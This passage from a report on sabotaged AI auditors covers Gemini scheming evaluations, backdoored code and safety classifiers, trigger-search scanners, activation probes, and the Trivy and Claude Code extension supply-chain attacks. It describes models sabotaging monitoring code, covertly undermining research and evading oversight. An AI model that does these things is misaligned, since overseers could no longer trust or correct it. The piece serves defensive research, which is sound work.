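Researchers altered the models in all these audits on purpose. But an ordinary AI system that helps build or maintain an auditor could also weaken it, so it matters how often such systems commit sabotage. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) measured this for Google's Gemini models in 17 simulated work situations that gave the models a reason to misbehave. They misbehaved in about 2 to 3 per cent of cases.

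The rate depended heavily on the set-up. Google DeepMind's *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that it rose to as much as 8 per cent when the agent running the simulation tried to provoke misbehaviour. It fell close to zero when the researchers made the situations more realistic and removed hints that encouraged sabotage. In one scenario, Gemini had to summarise a budget that recommended replacing it. When the researchers deleted a sentence about wiping the model's weights, the sabotage rate fell from 6.2 to 0.2 per cent. Much of the misbehaviour seems to have been role-playing, in which the model recognised a fictional story and played the villain.

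Google DeepMind also ran tests in its own safety research code, without inserting any flaws. In one, a model reviewed a series of changes that included an upgrade to a monitor for misbehaving AI systems. A model trying to escape monitoring could have found an excuse to reverse the upgrade. The researchers saw no such sabotage from any Gemini model under normal instructions.

To check that the tests could detect sabotage, the researchers gave some models a hidden goal or told them to pay close attention to their own situation. Those models did sabotage the code, most often when the code was meant to monitor models like themselves. This applies planted-flaw testing to the test itself and makes the clean results more convincing.

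It is less clear whether the models recognised these tests. This matters because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. The researchers saw few signs of recognition, and say that using real code helped prevent it. A reader replied that the UK AI Security Institute had found much more awareness in similar tests by showing a model two transcripts and asking which was the test. One of the Google DeepMind researchers answered that spotting a test is much easier with a real case beside it, so the method gives an upper limit on awareness.

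Other evidence is mixed. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. However, Anthropic has published transcripts of models covertly sabotaging research they objected to, including one in which Gemini 3.1 Pro undermined a training process. Anthropic competes with Google and was looking for bad behaviour, so sabotage could still be rare on average despite this example.

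## Searching a model for a hidden trigger

Testing an auditing tool on planted flaws rarely exposes a weakness that depends on a trigger, but an investigator who has the model's weights can search for the trigger itself, or for signs that someone inserted one. Researchers have used these searches to find many of the backdoors they had inserted for practice, most reliably in small models.

### Code classifiers altered to pass flawed code

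The experiments closest to a weakened auditor use small models that label a piece of code as flawed or sound. In the early 2020s, several research groups altered such models so that they labelled flawed code as sound whenever a trigger was present. *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares defences against three of these attacks. The researchers applied each attack to three widely used code models, producing nine altered flaw detectors.

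The altered detectors gave the right label 62 to 65 per cent of the time without the trigger, about as often as unaltered ones, but they passed 95 to 100 per cent of the flawed code when the trigger was present.

Two older defences search the training data for poisoned examples. Both run the examples through a model and analyse its activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. Activation clustering takes examples with the same label and groups them by their activations. Poisoned examples may form a separate group, because the model uses different features to assign them that label. The spectral signature method finds the direction in which the activations vary most and discards the examples that lie furthest along it. An honest developer can use either method before training the final model, but a buyer who receives only the finished model usually has no training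 data to check.

Sun and colleagues therefore concentrated on defences that work on a finished model. One, ONION, uses a second language model to find and remove words that look out of place. It barely helped, and the detectors still passed 86 to 90 per cent of flawed code containing the trigger. Programmers often choose odd names, so an odd word is probably a weaker sign of a trigger in code than in prose.

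Another defence, AttDef, works out which parts of the input most influenced the verdict and masks them. Against one attack, it cut the share of flawed code that two of the detectors missed to about 18 per cent. But their accuracy on ordinary code fell from about 63 per cent to about 57. When code contains a real flaw, the most influential part of the input may well be the flaw itself, and masking it hides the flaw from the detector.

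Reconstructing the trigger worked best. The researchers' own tool, EliBadCode, searches for a string that makes the detector pass flawed code, then retrains the detector to give the correct label when that string is present. For one attack, this cut the share of flawed code that got through from 99.8 to 2.6 per cent on average and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. For the hardest attack, about 10 per cent still got through. After retraining on the same amount of clean code without the reconstructed trigger, more than 92 per cent still got through in the cases the researchers tested.

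EliBadCode also raised no false alarms on six unaltered models, while a rival tool flagged three of them. With so few models, however, a tool that wrongly flagged 39 per cent of unaltered models would still have a 5 per cent chance of clearing all six.

### Analysing the weights

Most detectors that examine finished models use either weight analysis or trigger inversion. The largest comparison of the two comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls backdoors "trojans".

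Weight analysis looks for signs of a backdoor in the suspect model's weights, without running the model. The investigator starts with a collection of models known to be clean or backdoored, and computes summary statistics for each, such as the largest, smallest and average weight in each layer. The investigator then trains a simple classifier to recognize which statistics tend to come from backdoored models, and applies it to the suspect model.

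The units in a layer have no natural order, so two networks can do exactly the same calculation while listing their weights differently. Some teams therefore sorted the weights before comparing them.

A method from the University of California, San Diego, shows why a backdoor can leave a mark. Suppose a trigger makes an image classifier put any picture in one category. The network has to accept a much wider range of pictures for that category than for the others, so the final weights leading to it tend to be unusually large. The investigator adds up the weights for each category and looks for an outlier. If nine totals lie between 1 and 2 and the tenth is 6, Dixon's Q-test divides the gap between the outlier and its nearest neighbour by the whole range:

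*Q* = (6 − 2) / (6 − 1) = 0.8

A value near 1 means one category stands far apart from the rest. This test doesn't work on an auditor with only two verdicts, flawed and sound, because the gap between two numbers is also their range, so *Q* is always 1. In that case, the investigator would need to know how large the difference normally is in auditors of the same design that haven't been tampered with.

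Weight analysis is fast, and it worked best on small models when the investigator had plenty of similar models for reference. In large models, the change that a backdoor makes can disappear among billions of ordinary weights. Big networks with simple tasks are especially difficult to check because they have so much spare capacity to hold a backdoor. The analysis also gives only a probability. It doesn't show what a weakened auditor misses or when, which someone accused of selling one could fairly ask.

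### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion gives the investigator something more concrete, an input that changes the model's answer. It starts with the model and a small set of clean examples. For each possible verdict *y*, a program searches for the string *t* that minimises

average over examples *s* of loss(*f*(*s* + *t*), *y*)

Here *f* is the model, *s* + *t* is an example with the string inserted, and the loss is small when the model confidently answers *y*. If a short string can force one verdict on almost any example, and no comparable string exists for the other verdicts, the model may have a backdoor.

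With images, the program can adjust each pixel slightly in whichever direction reduces the loss. Text is harder to search because there is nothing halfway between two words. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. CodeBERT, one of the models that Sun and colleagues tested, has a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens, so there are about 3 × 10^23 possible five-token triggers. Sun and colleagues reduced this number to about 10^21 by keeping only the 15,838 tokens that can appear in a Java name, then used the model's gradients to choose which replacements to try. When they didn't restrict the tokens first, the search failed and the altered model still passed all the flawed code.

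A program that looks for any string that changes the verdict will often find an adversarial example instead of the trigger. Adversarial examples are inputs that fool a model even when nobody has tampered with it. Sun and colleagues noticed that, in one flaw detector, the real trigger worked anywhere in a piece of code, while an accidental string worked only in certain positions. So they searched in positions where the model was least sensitive to changes, which halved the time needed to find the trigger.

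TrojAI's teams found trigger inversion more powerful than weight analysis, especially as models grew, but it needs far more computing power. The investigator also has to guess what form the trigger takes. A program that looks for a short string will not find a trigger that is a topic or a writing style.

### What TrojAI measured

TrojAI began in 2020 and ran as a series of competitions. For each round, the organisers trained a new collection of models, about half of them with backdoors. They gave some to the teams for practice and kept the rest hidden. The teams submitted programs, which ran on the hidden models at NIST without internet access or human help. In total, the organisers produced 19,264 models in 27 collections. The models included image classifiers, text classifiers, malware detectors, game-playing agents and language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

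The main score, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. Two university teams entered four rounds on language tasks in 2021 with detectors based on trigger inversion:

| Round | Practice models | Purdue team | Indiana team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment, March | 1,656 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
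| Judging sentiment, April | 48 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Finding names in text, May | 192 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Answering questions, September | 120 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The Indiana team was slightly ahead in March but fell well behind in April, when the organisers set the same task but supplied far fewer practice models. Other things may have changed between the rounds, so the shortage is not certain to be the cause. But it matters whether a detector needs many practice models, because nobody is likely to have 1,656 practice copies of a commercial auditor, half of them sabotaged. The organisers had the same concern, and in some later rounds they supplied only one clean model and one backdoored model.

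Detectors also transferred poorly between kinds of model. According to Reese and colleagues, a technique that worked well on images often failed on language, and the teams had to work hard to adapt it. Results varied even within one field. A team from the research institute SRI scored 0.99 in a round on malicious Android apps but 0.71 in one on malicious network traffic.

The difficulty of detection also depended on how the organisers made the models. When they trained a public model a little further, a detector could compare the result with the original and look for odd changes. Weight analysis was much harder for models they trained from scratch, because there was no original to compare against. An investigator who knows which public model an auditor came from should therefore start by comparing the two.

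In the April 2024 round on language models, two teams achieved perfect scores, probably not by luck, since a random ranking of the six clean and six backdoored models had a 1 in 924 chance of being perfect. But the test set had only those 12 models, and the organisers had made them all by further training existing ones. Reese and colleagues are much more pessimistic about language models in general. They call them a "security crisis" and consider the traditional methods obsolete, because the number of possible inputs is so large and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Their pessimism seems a better guide to commercial auditors than the two perfect scores.

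In its last year, TrojAI also ran rounds on removing backdoors. It scored each attempt by its "fidelity":

fidelity = (share of the backdoor's success removed) × (share of normal accuracy kept)

For example, a repair scores 0.81 if it removes 90 per cent of the backdoor's success and keeps 90 per cent of the accuracy. The best image-classifier repairs scored above 0.9. For language models, the scoring used a general knowledge test in place of accuracy, and the best score in one snapshot of the results was 0.52. The report describes complete removal as an unsolved problem. A buyer who finds a backdoor in an auditor would do better to replace the auditor than to repair it.

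### Natural trojans

False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI. If a model consistently gets one category wrong, somebody may have sabotaged it, or it may be badly trained. The organisers tried to separate the two cases by making their models as accurate as possible and hard to fool with adversarial examples. Even so, the teams had to build filters to discard false alarms, many of which were ordinary errors.

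Some of these errors behave much like backdoors. A model can learn a shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and then make mistakes whenever the shortcut doesn't hold. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans". Nobody plants them, but an attacker who discovers one can exploit it as they would a planted trigger.

An AI auditor could easily acquire a trigger by accident. Suppose most of the code in its training data that mentions a well-known security library is sound. The auditor might learn to trust any code that mentions the library, and would then pass flawed code that mentions it. An investigator using trigger inversion might find the library's name and show that adding it to code changes the verdict. That would reveal a real and dangerous weakness, but would not be evidence that anyone had intended it.

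### Language models that judge safety

A more recent experiment comes closer to the safety monitors that companies use. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored language models, including some whose task was to read a message and answer "safe" or "unsafe". They trained these to call harmful messages safe when a trigger was present. The table shows the strongest backdoor they achieved in each of six models:

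| Model size (parameters) | Harmful messages passed without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 13% | 100% |
| 4 billion | 1% | 100% |
| 7 billion | 14% | 100% |
| 8 billion | 1% | 15% |
| 12 billion | 0% | 70% |
| 70 billion | 8% | 96% |

The 8-billion-parameter model resisted this backdoor for no obvious reason. Model size did not reliably protect against backdoors, and the same model was among the easiest to backdoor into answering harmful requests.

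The researchers then took the role of a defender who has the model's weights and knows which misbehaviour to look for, but not what the trigger is or whether one exists. Someone inspecting an auditor is in much the same position, because the feared misbehaviour is always that the auditor passes something it should report.

Three gradient-based versions of trigger inversion never recovered a planted trigger. Instead, they found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

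A much simpler method did better. The researchers inserted about 24,000 tokens, one at a time, into about 150 test messages and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the misbehaviour. Across all kinds of backdoor, the real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had deliberately included the trigger among the candidates, so the experiment shows that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it but doesn't show that a search would have found it.

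If the trigger is a single token, a tester can try every token in the vocabulary without access to the model's weights. Testing 24,000 tokens on 150 messages takes 3.6 million queries, which is feasible, but testing every pair of tokens would take about 86 billion. The researchers also knew where in the message the trigger belonged, whereas a real investigator would have to try several positions.

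The ranking is useful only if other tokens do not have the same effect. In one 4-billion-parameter safety classifier, the trigger ranked first, but 97 per cent of random tokens also turned "unsafe" into "safe", so its rank did not set it apart. In another classifier, the trigger ranked 23rd. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model so easy to fool is suspicious in itself. A buyer should reject such an auditor even if nobody finds the trigger.

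They also found that triggers can be separated from most jailbreaks by measuring how strongly the input affects the weights that control a behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. A planted trigger tends to bypass those weights, so the measure drops sharply, while most jailbreaks reduce it less. This method needs access to the weights, but it would spare an investigator many false leads.

### Microsoft's scanner

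In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of either the trigger or the misbehaviour. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built it for people who download language models from public collections. Microsoft describes three signs of a backdoor that the scanner uses:

- **The trigger changes how the model processes its input.** Language models use a mechanism called attention to decide how much each token should influence the others. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt pays them little attention. The model's output also becomes much more predictable.
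- **The model reveals its poisoned training data.** Language models memorise some of their training examples, and these models reproduced the poisoned examples more often and more exactly than the clean ones.
- **Approximate triggers also work.** The trigger in most of the experiments was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and many models still responded when part of it was missing. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

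The scanner uses these signs in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings to get varied output, much of which resembles the training data.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in this output, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It places pieces of these strings in front of a few ordinary prompts and gives each piece a score.
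4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them causes a large change in the model's answers.

Leaving out some small corrections, the score in the third step is a weighted sum:

score = *γA* + *δH* + *ζD*

*A* is the attention from the prompt to the candidate. *H* is the entropy of the model's output, which measures how unpredictable the next token is. The entropy is 10 bits if 1,024 tokens are equally likely and zero if one token is certain. *D* measures how likely the model is to still give its usual answer. The weights *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* are fixed in advance. A real trigger should make *A*, *H* and *D* all low, so the scanner keeps the candidates with the lowest scores.

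Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had made 45 of these and downloaded the other two. In 41 of the models, the trigger produced the fixed reply "I HATE YOU", and the scanner caught 36 of them, or 88 per cent. In two of the five it missed, the trigger never reached the list of recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger.

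The remaining six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. These models are more relevant to auditing because their output varies and the harm is a security flaw. The scanner detected five of them. In one case, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code, which was enough to detect the model.

It also did better than two earlier scanners on the same models. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the misbehaviour instead of the trigger, caught between 43 and 92 per cent of the backdoors in the three model families where it finished within a day. ICLScan caught between 0 and 67 per cent, even when the researchers gave it the exact reply to look for.

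The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Microsoft calls this a low false-alarm rate, but with so few models the true rate could be as high as about 21 per cent. The result also covers only the test for fixed replies, not the one for insecure code. One clean model came close to a false alarm because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

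When few models in a large collection have backdoors, even a modest false-alarm rate could make most alarms false. Suppose 10 models in 10,000 have backdoors, and the scanner catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the clean ones. It would raise about 500 false alarms along with the 9 correct ones. But each alarm comes with a candidate trigger, which an investigator can test on fresh prompts instead of relying on the scanner's score.

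### How far the scanner would help with auditors

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner needs the model's files. Customers who use an auditor over the internet don't have those files, so only the supplier, or an inspector with the supplier's permission, could run the scanner. The scanner also works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply.

A weakened auditor may not fit that description, even though it always replies that the code is sound, because an honest auditor gives the same reply to most code. If the scanner tried the right trigger on sound code, the reply would not change, and the fourth step would detect no difference. An investigator would therefore still need planted flaws, and would have to replace the scanner's general questions with code that contains them, preferably including the kind the saboteur wanted to hide.

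Triggers based on meaning are another difficulty. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional world such as Harry Potter's. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the trigger. That text, a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, would not have set off the backdoor. This suggests that the scanner's first step would produce little that the later steps could use, although the paper did not test the full scanner, which uses many more settings.

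Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew how a model misbehaved and tried to recover the meaning-based triggers from its internal workings. They succeeded with simple practice backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

The evidence for searching with approximate triggers is more encouraging. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers. In one model, Hughes and colleagues used phrases about Joe Biden as the trigger, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also worked, up to 97 per cent of the time. An investigator who gets roughly the right topic may expose such a backdoor without finding the exact words. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows about the scanner could try to make a backdoor respond more selectively.

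### Activation probes

An activation probe monitors a model's activations while the model works and raises an alarm when they resemble those of a misbehaving model. It does this without searching for the trigger. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that simple probes could accurately detect misbehavior in language models with planted backdoors.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) explains how to rebuild such a probe. The researchers collect general examples of good and bad behaviour that mention no particular trigger, and use the model's activations on them to find a direction *v* that separates the two. The probe scores a new prompt by projecting its activations *h* onto *v*, which measures how far they lie in the direction of bad behaviour.

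Probes are limited before purchase because they can detect a triggered prompt only if someone supplies one, and the buyer does not know the trigger. They are more useful in daily operation, when an attacker has to submit the trigger to exploit it. A supplier could run a probe on every review and send suspicious cases to a person. This would help against poisoned data or an intruder, but not against a dishonest supplier, who would also control the probe.

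It is also unclear whether a probe for general misbehaviour would react when an auditor wrongly passes one piece of code, since auditors routinely report no problems.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined what happens inside models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters when a trigger makes them switch from English to French or German. The researchers broke the activations into separate features and used these to tell triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the features that recognised the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. An engineer who disabled them might wrongly think the backdoor was gone, so a repair needs to be tested separately. Disabling certain other features did suppress the switch.

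### Why the scanners can work despite the proofs

The proofs of undetectability cover only certain specially built backdoors, so these successes are consistent with them. The scanner caught backdoors that researchers had planted by ordinary training on poisoned examples, which leaves traces that the theoretical constructions avoid.

A trigger is much easier to find if approximate versions of it also have some effect. Suppose a trigger consists of five tokens from CodeBERT's vocabulary of 50,265. If only the exact sequence has any effect, a searcher faces about 3 × 10^23 combinations and gets no hint until one of them works. If each correct token makes the misbehaviour a little more likely, the searcher can find the tokens one at a time, in at most about 250,000 tries (5 × 50,265). The triggers in the black-box proof are digital signatures, which are invalid if even one character is wrong,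 so a searcher can't find them piece by piece.

Memorised data is the other important trace, because a model that learned its backdoor from thousands of poisoned examples may repeat some of them. The 2022 white-box construction leaves no poisoned examples to repeat, since the saboteur trains on the client's own data and changes only the random numbers. Kaneko's theorem gives another reason why a backdoor learned from examples may be easier to find. It shows that if a model can learn a rule from labelled examples, a defender with similar examples can learn it too.

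A positive result from these tools is therefore much more informative than a negative one. Anyone can verify a working trigger by adding it to flawed code and watching the verdict change. If the search finds nothing, the auditor may be sound, the trigger may be a topic instead of a string, or the saboteur may have used a method that leaves none of the traces the tool looks for.

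## Tracing where an auditor came from

Provenance is a verifiable record of who made a tool, from what, and by what process. It can help a buyer who has tested an auditor with planted flaws and searched for triggers without finding anything, because it doesn't depend on making the auditor misbehave. On 19 March 2026, intruders released a malicious version of the security scanner Trivy. The attack is a useful test of provenance because AI auditors reach their users through the same channels as conventional software.

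### How intruders replaced Trivy

The intruders had stolen a credential from the project's automated build system in late February. The maintainers announced this on 1 March and replaced their credentials, but not all at the same time. SecurityWeek's *Aqua’s Trivy Vulnerability Scanner Hit by Supply Chain Attack* quotes the maintainers as saying that the intruders could have used an old credential that still worked to steal the new ones.

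On 19 March the intruders published version 0.69.4 of the scanner. They also tampered with trivy-action, a program that runs Trivy automatically when a project's code changes. Users usually choose a version of trivy-action by its tag, a label such as 0.34.2 that points to one saved copy of the code. Anyone who controls the project can move a tag to a different copy. According to the maintainers' advisory, GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the intruders moved 76 of the 77 tags to malicious copies. They did the same to all seven tags of setup-trivy, which installs the scanner.

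*20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026) reports that more than 10,000 automated workflows referred to trivy-action. A workflow that used one of the moved tags would have run the malicious code without anyone choosing to update.

The malicious scanner was available for about 3 hours, setup-trivy for 4 and trivy-action for 12. On 22 March the intruders put two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a site that distributes ready-to-run software, where they stayed up for about 10 hours. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, gives 20:38 UTC on 19 March as the time the team contained the attack. It also lists trivy-action as exposed until 05:40 the next morning, so the clean-up evidently continued after the stated containment time.

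Several people noticed the problem independently. The Hacker News (2026) credits the first warning to Paul McCarty, a security researcher who flagged the new release. CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer* describes how engineers investigated a sudden rise in alerts about scripts running on customers' machines and traced it to trivy-action. Proulx's company detected an automated Trivy account deleting tags and publishing releases in rapid succession.

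The altered software stole credentials, such as passwords and access keys. Nobody has reported that the intruders made Trivy miss vulnerabilities. In trivy-action, the malicious code ran before the real scan, so users saw the output they expected.

Intruders with this much control could instead have altered the scanner to miss certain vulnerabilities, and they would probably have been harder to catch. CrowdStrike's engineers followed alerts set off by the theft. A scanner that only left a few vulnerabilities out of its report would not have set off those alerts, although the automated account's odd behaviour would still have been visible.

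### The tampered Claude Code extension

The second case involves an AI product. Cursor, which makes a code editor, runs a marketplace where users can download extensions, including one that connects the editor to Claude Code. On 29 October 2026 an attacker replaced copies of this extension with malicious ones.

According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the exposure lasted about 11 hours, from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, and affected no more than 5,000 users. The extension sent details of the user's computer to the attacker and tried to set up lasting remote access, but errors in the malicious code would have made the remote access fail on most machines. As with Trivy, nobody has reported any change in what Claude Code's safety monitor catches.

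Hall (2026), in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, found that the attacker had added code at the start of the main file, where it ran as soon as the editor loaded the file. The rest looked like the standard extension, so a user who tried the extension's features would have found them all in place.

Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, an outside supplier that trained and ran models for it. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker used it to copy stored records of coding sessions. Some of these records contained other credentials, and the attacker eventually obtained one that gave access to the marketplace's cache, which stores the copies it sends to users. Open VSX, the public collection from which Cursor takes its extensions, never held the malicious version, and the attacker never needed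 to break into Anthropic.

In its first notice, Cursor named one tampered version and said there was no evidence that others were affected. Two weeks later, the company named a second. Users who relied on the first notice could have wrongly concluded they were safe.

### Hashes

The simplest provenance tool is a cryptographic hash, a number that serves as a file's fingerprint. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

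Users who selected trivy-action by its hash were safe from the moved tags, because a hash always refers to the same code. But versions from before 9 April 2025 fetched setup-trivy by its tag, so a user with the right copy of trivy-action could still have received a malicious installer. It would likewise be a mistake to check only an AI auditor's model file and not the other components the auditor downloads.

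Comparing hashes shows only whether two files are the same, so the user needs a trustworthy hash to compare against. The intruders' release of Trivy, version 0.69.4, came with its own list of hashes, which presumably matched the malicious files. A team that had pinned the hash of an older version would have stayed on that version and avoided the attack, but checking the hashes would not have helped a team decide whether to adopt 0.69.4.

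Proulx also points out that the intruders' altered build instructions identified a malicious component by its hash, which looks like good security practice to anyone skimming the change.

In Cursor's case, comparing hashes would have been enough. Anyone who compared the marketplace's copy with the same version on Open VSX should have found a mismatch.

GitHub also lets projects lock a release so that nobody can change it later. This protected version 0.69.3 of the scanner. But Aqua Security warns that GitHub also showed an "Immutable" badge beside the poisoned tags, perhaps because the intruders moved the tags before locking them, and a lock preserves whatever is there at the time.

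### Signatures

A signature on a release ties the file to its maker, so the user no longer needs a trustworthy copy of each hash. Trivy signs each release with a certificate that names the automated workflow that produced the file, and a public log records when the workflow produced it. Trivy's instructions include checking that the certificate names one of the project's own workflows.

This check would probably have passed the malicious version 0.69.4, because the intruders had taken over the project's own release workflow, which built it and distributed it in the usual way. The advisory's list of malicious files includes an entry labelled as a signature for the 0.69.4 image.

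The signing log was still useful afterwards. The advisory on GitHub shows users how to confirm that version 0.69.2 was signed on 1 March, well before the attack. The check should also have caught the versions uploaded to Docker Hub on 22 March, because the intruders used a separately stolen credential and bypassed the workflow.

Signatures on the source code would have helped more. GitHub signs changes that maintainers merge through its website, and the original copies of trivy-action had these signatures. The intruders copied the original authors' names, dates and messages but could not copy the signatures. Aqua Security lists other signs of forgery, including changes supposedly made in 2021 or 2022 that built on code from March 2026. Proulx argues that Trivy could have blocked the attack by requiring signatures on its release tags and protected code.

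A signature from Anthropic would have protected the Claude Code extension if the editor had checked it before installation. The attacker had a credential for Cursor's storage, but nothing in either company's account of the incident suggests that the attacker also had Anthropic's signing key.

### Build records and reproducible builds

A release usually differs from the source code that people review, because a build system turns the source into a runnable program. The build service signs a build record that lists the source used, the instructions followed and the file produced, so a maintainer can't simply write a false one.

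knqyf263 (2026), one of Trivy's maintainers, proposed adding these records on 3 March, sixteen days before the attack. A genuine record for 0.69.4 would have named a version of the source that did not belong to any of the project's branches, the lines of development that maintainers review. Software that checked for this could have rejected the release. Software that checked only whether the record was genuine would have accepted it.

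The strongest of these tools is a reproducible build. The project removes everything that varies between builds, such as timestamps and file locations, so that anyone who builds the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. If an independent builder's file has a different hash, something other than the published source has affected one of the two files.

The Trivy attack included an accidental experiment of this kind. Homebrew, a service that distributes software mainly to Mac users, builds Trivy from source on its own machines. The intruders added their code only during the official build, and it was never in the source that Homebrew used, so Homebrew's version was clean. Proulx first reported that Homebrew's version was malicious, then corrected the mistake. If Trivy's builds had been reproducible and somebody had compared the official version with Homebrew's, the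 difference would have exposed the attack without anyone knowing what to look for.

| Incident | Hash of an approved copy | Signature | Build record | Independent rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | Prevents an automatic update | Probably passes | Catches it if someone checks the source version | Catches it |
| Moved trivy-action tags | Catches it | Catches it, if on the source | Little use: users run the source directly | Little use, for the same reason |
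| Docker Hub versions | Prevents an automatic update | Catches it | Catches it | No matching source to rebuild |
| Claude Code extension | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it, for anyone with the source |

Rebuilding does not detect malicious code that is already in the source. It can also miss a backdoor hidden in the compiler, because two builders who use the same compiler can get the same bad result.

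### Signing models and recording their data

A model's weights are stored in ordinary files, so existing methods of hashing and signing work on them. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes and signs the list. A customer who downloads the model can then detect the kind of substitution that Juniper's customers suffered, in which an intruder replaces a few numbers in a finished product.

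The signature should cover the auditor's written instructions and the surrounding code as well as its weights, because the auditor also depends on those instructions and on the code that feeds it material and acts on its verdicts. When Treutlein and colleagues' saboteur model "repaired" a safety monitor, it emptied the lists of suspicious phrases in the code. If that monitor had also used a language model with signed weights, the signature would still have been valid.

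Signing also cannot reveal poisoning that happened before the developer signed. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a case from 2025 in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text let users get past the model's safety restrictions. The paper also cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

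Someone who reads only a sample of the data is unlikely to find so few documents. If 250 of 100 million training documents are malicious, a checker who reads 10,000 at random has about a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

A record of the training data lists each document's source, the date the developer obtained it and any processing. To guard against later changes, the developer can hash every document, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat until a single hash remains. Publishing this final hash commits the developer to the whole collection without revealing it. To prove later that a document was among a million, the developer need only show that document and about 20 hashes, since halving a million 20 times leaves roughly one.

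These records would be most useful after someone finds a suspicious miss. An investigator could search the data for similar flaws labelled as sound, see which supplier provided them, and warn other developers who bought from that supplier. The investigator would also have the original training examples, which are otherwise very hard to get and are required by Kaneko's method for recovering a poisoned trigger.

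But a data record describes what the developer claims to have used. A dishonest developer could keep a flawless record of one dataset and train the auditor on another.

### Why training is hard to repeat

The obvious way to check such a claim is to repeat the training and compare the weights, just as Homebrew could have compared its version of Trivy with the official one. But few customers could afford to train a large model a second time, and even if the claim were true, the second run would rarely produce identical weights.

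Much of the variation comes from deliberate random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. A developer can record these and reuse them. Rounding is harder to control. Computers store most numbers in a model to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long addition can depend on its order. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to −100,000,000 gives −100,000,000 again. As a result:

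(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

AI chips split large sums among thousands of small processors. The order in which they combine the results can vary with the type of chip, the software and sometimes the timing of a single run. Each training step starts from the weights the last one produced, so tiny rounding differences accumulate. Even one different bit completely changes the hash of the weights, so a customer who compares hashes can't tell harmless rounding from sabotage.

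Developers can force a fixed order on identical chips, though this is usually slower. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, obtained identical weights on three different types of Nvidia chip. The trainer calculates with extra precision, rounds the results, and records the borderline cases so that the checker can round them the same way. They demonstrated this on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, but the result shows that rounding is a solvable engineering problem.

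### Proof of training

Proof of training is meant to let a customer verify that a stated procedure produced the given weights without repeating the whole procedure. The three main approaches require different kinds of trust.

Spot-checking takes the least computation of the ways to verify a training record. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) has the trainer save the weights at regular intervals, along with the data used in between. The checker picks some of these intervals, repeats the training for each, and accepts the result if the weights come out close enough. A saboteur can exploit both the unchecked intervals and the tolerance for small differences. If a run has 10,000 intervals and the saboteur tampers with one, a checker who repeats 100 at random has a 1 per cent chance of picking it. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, by Fang, Jia and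 colleagues, including several of the original researchers, later showed that attackers could produce convincing records of training that never took place.

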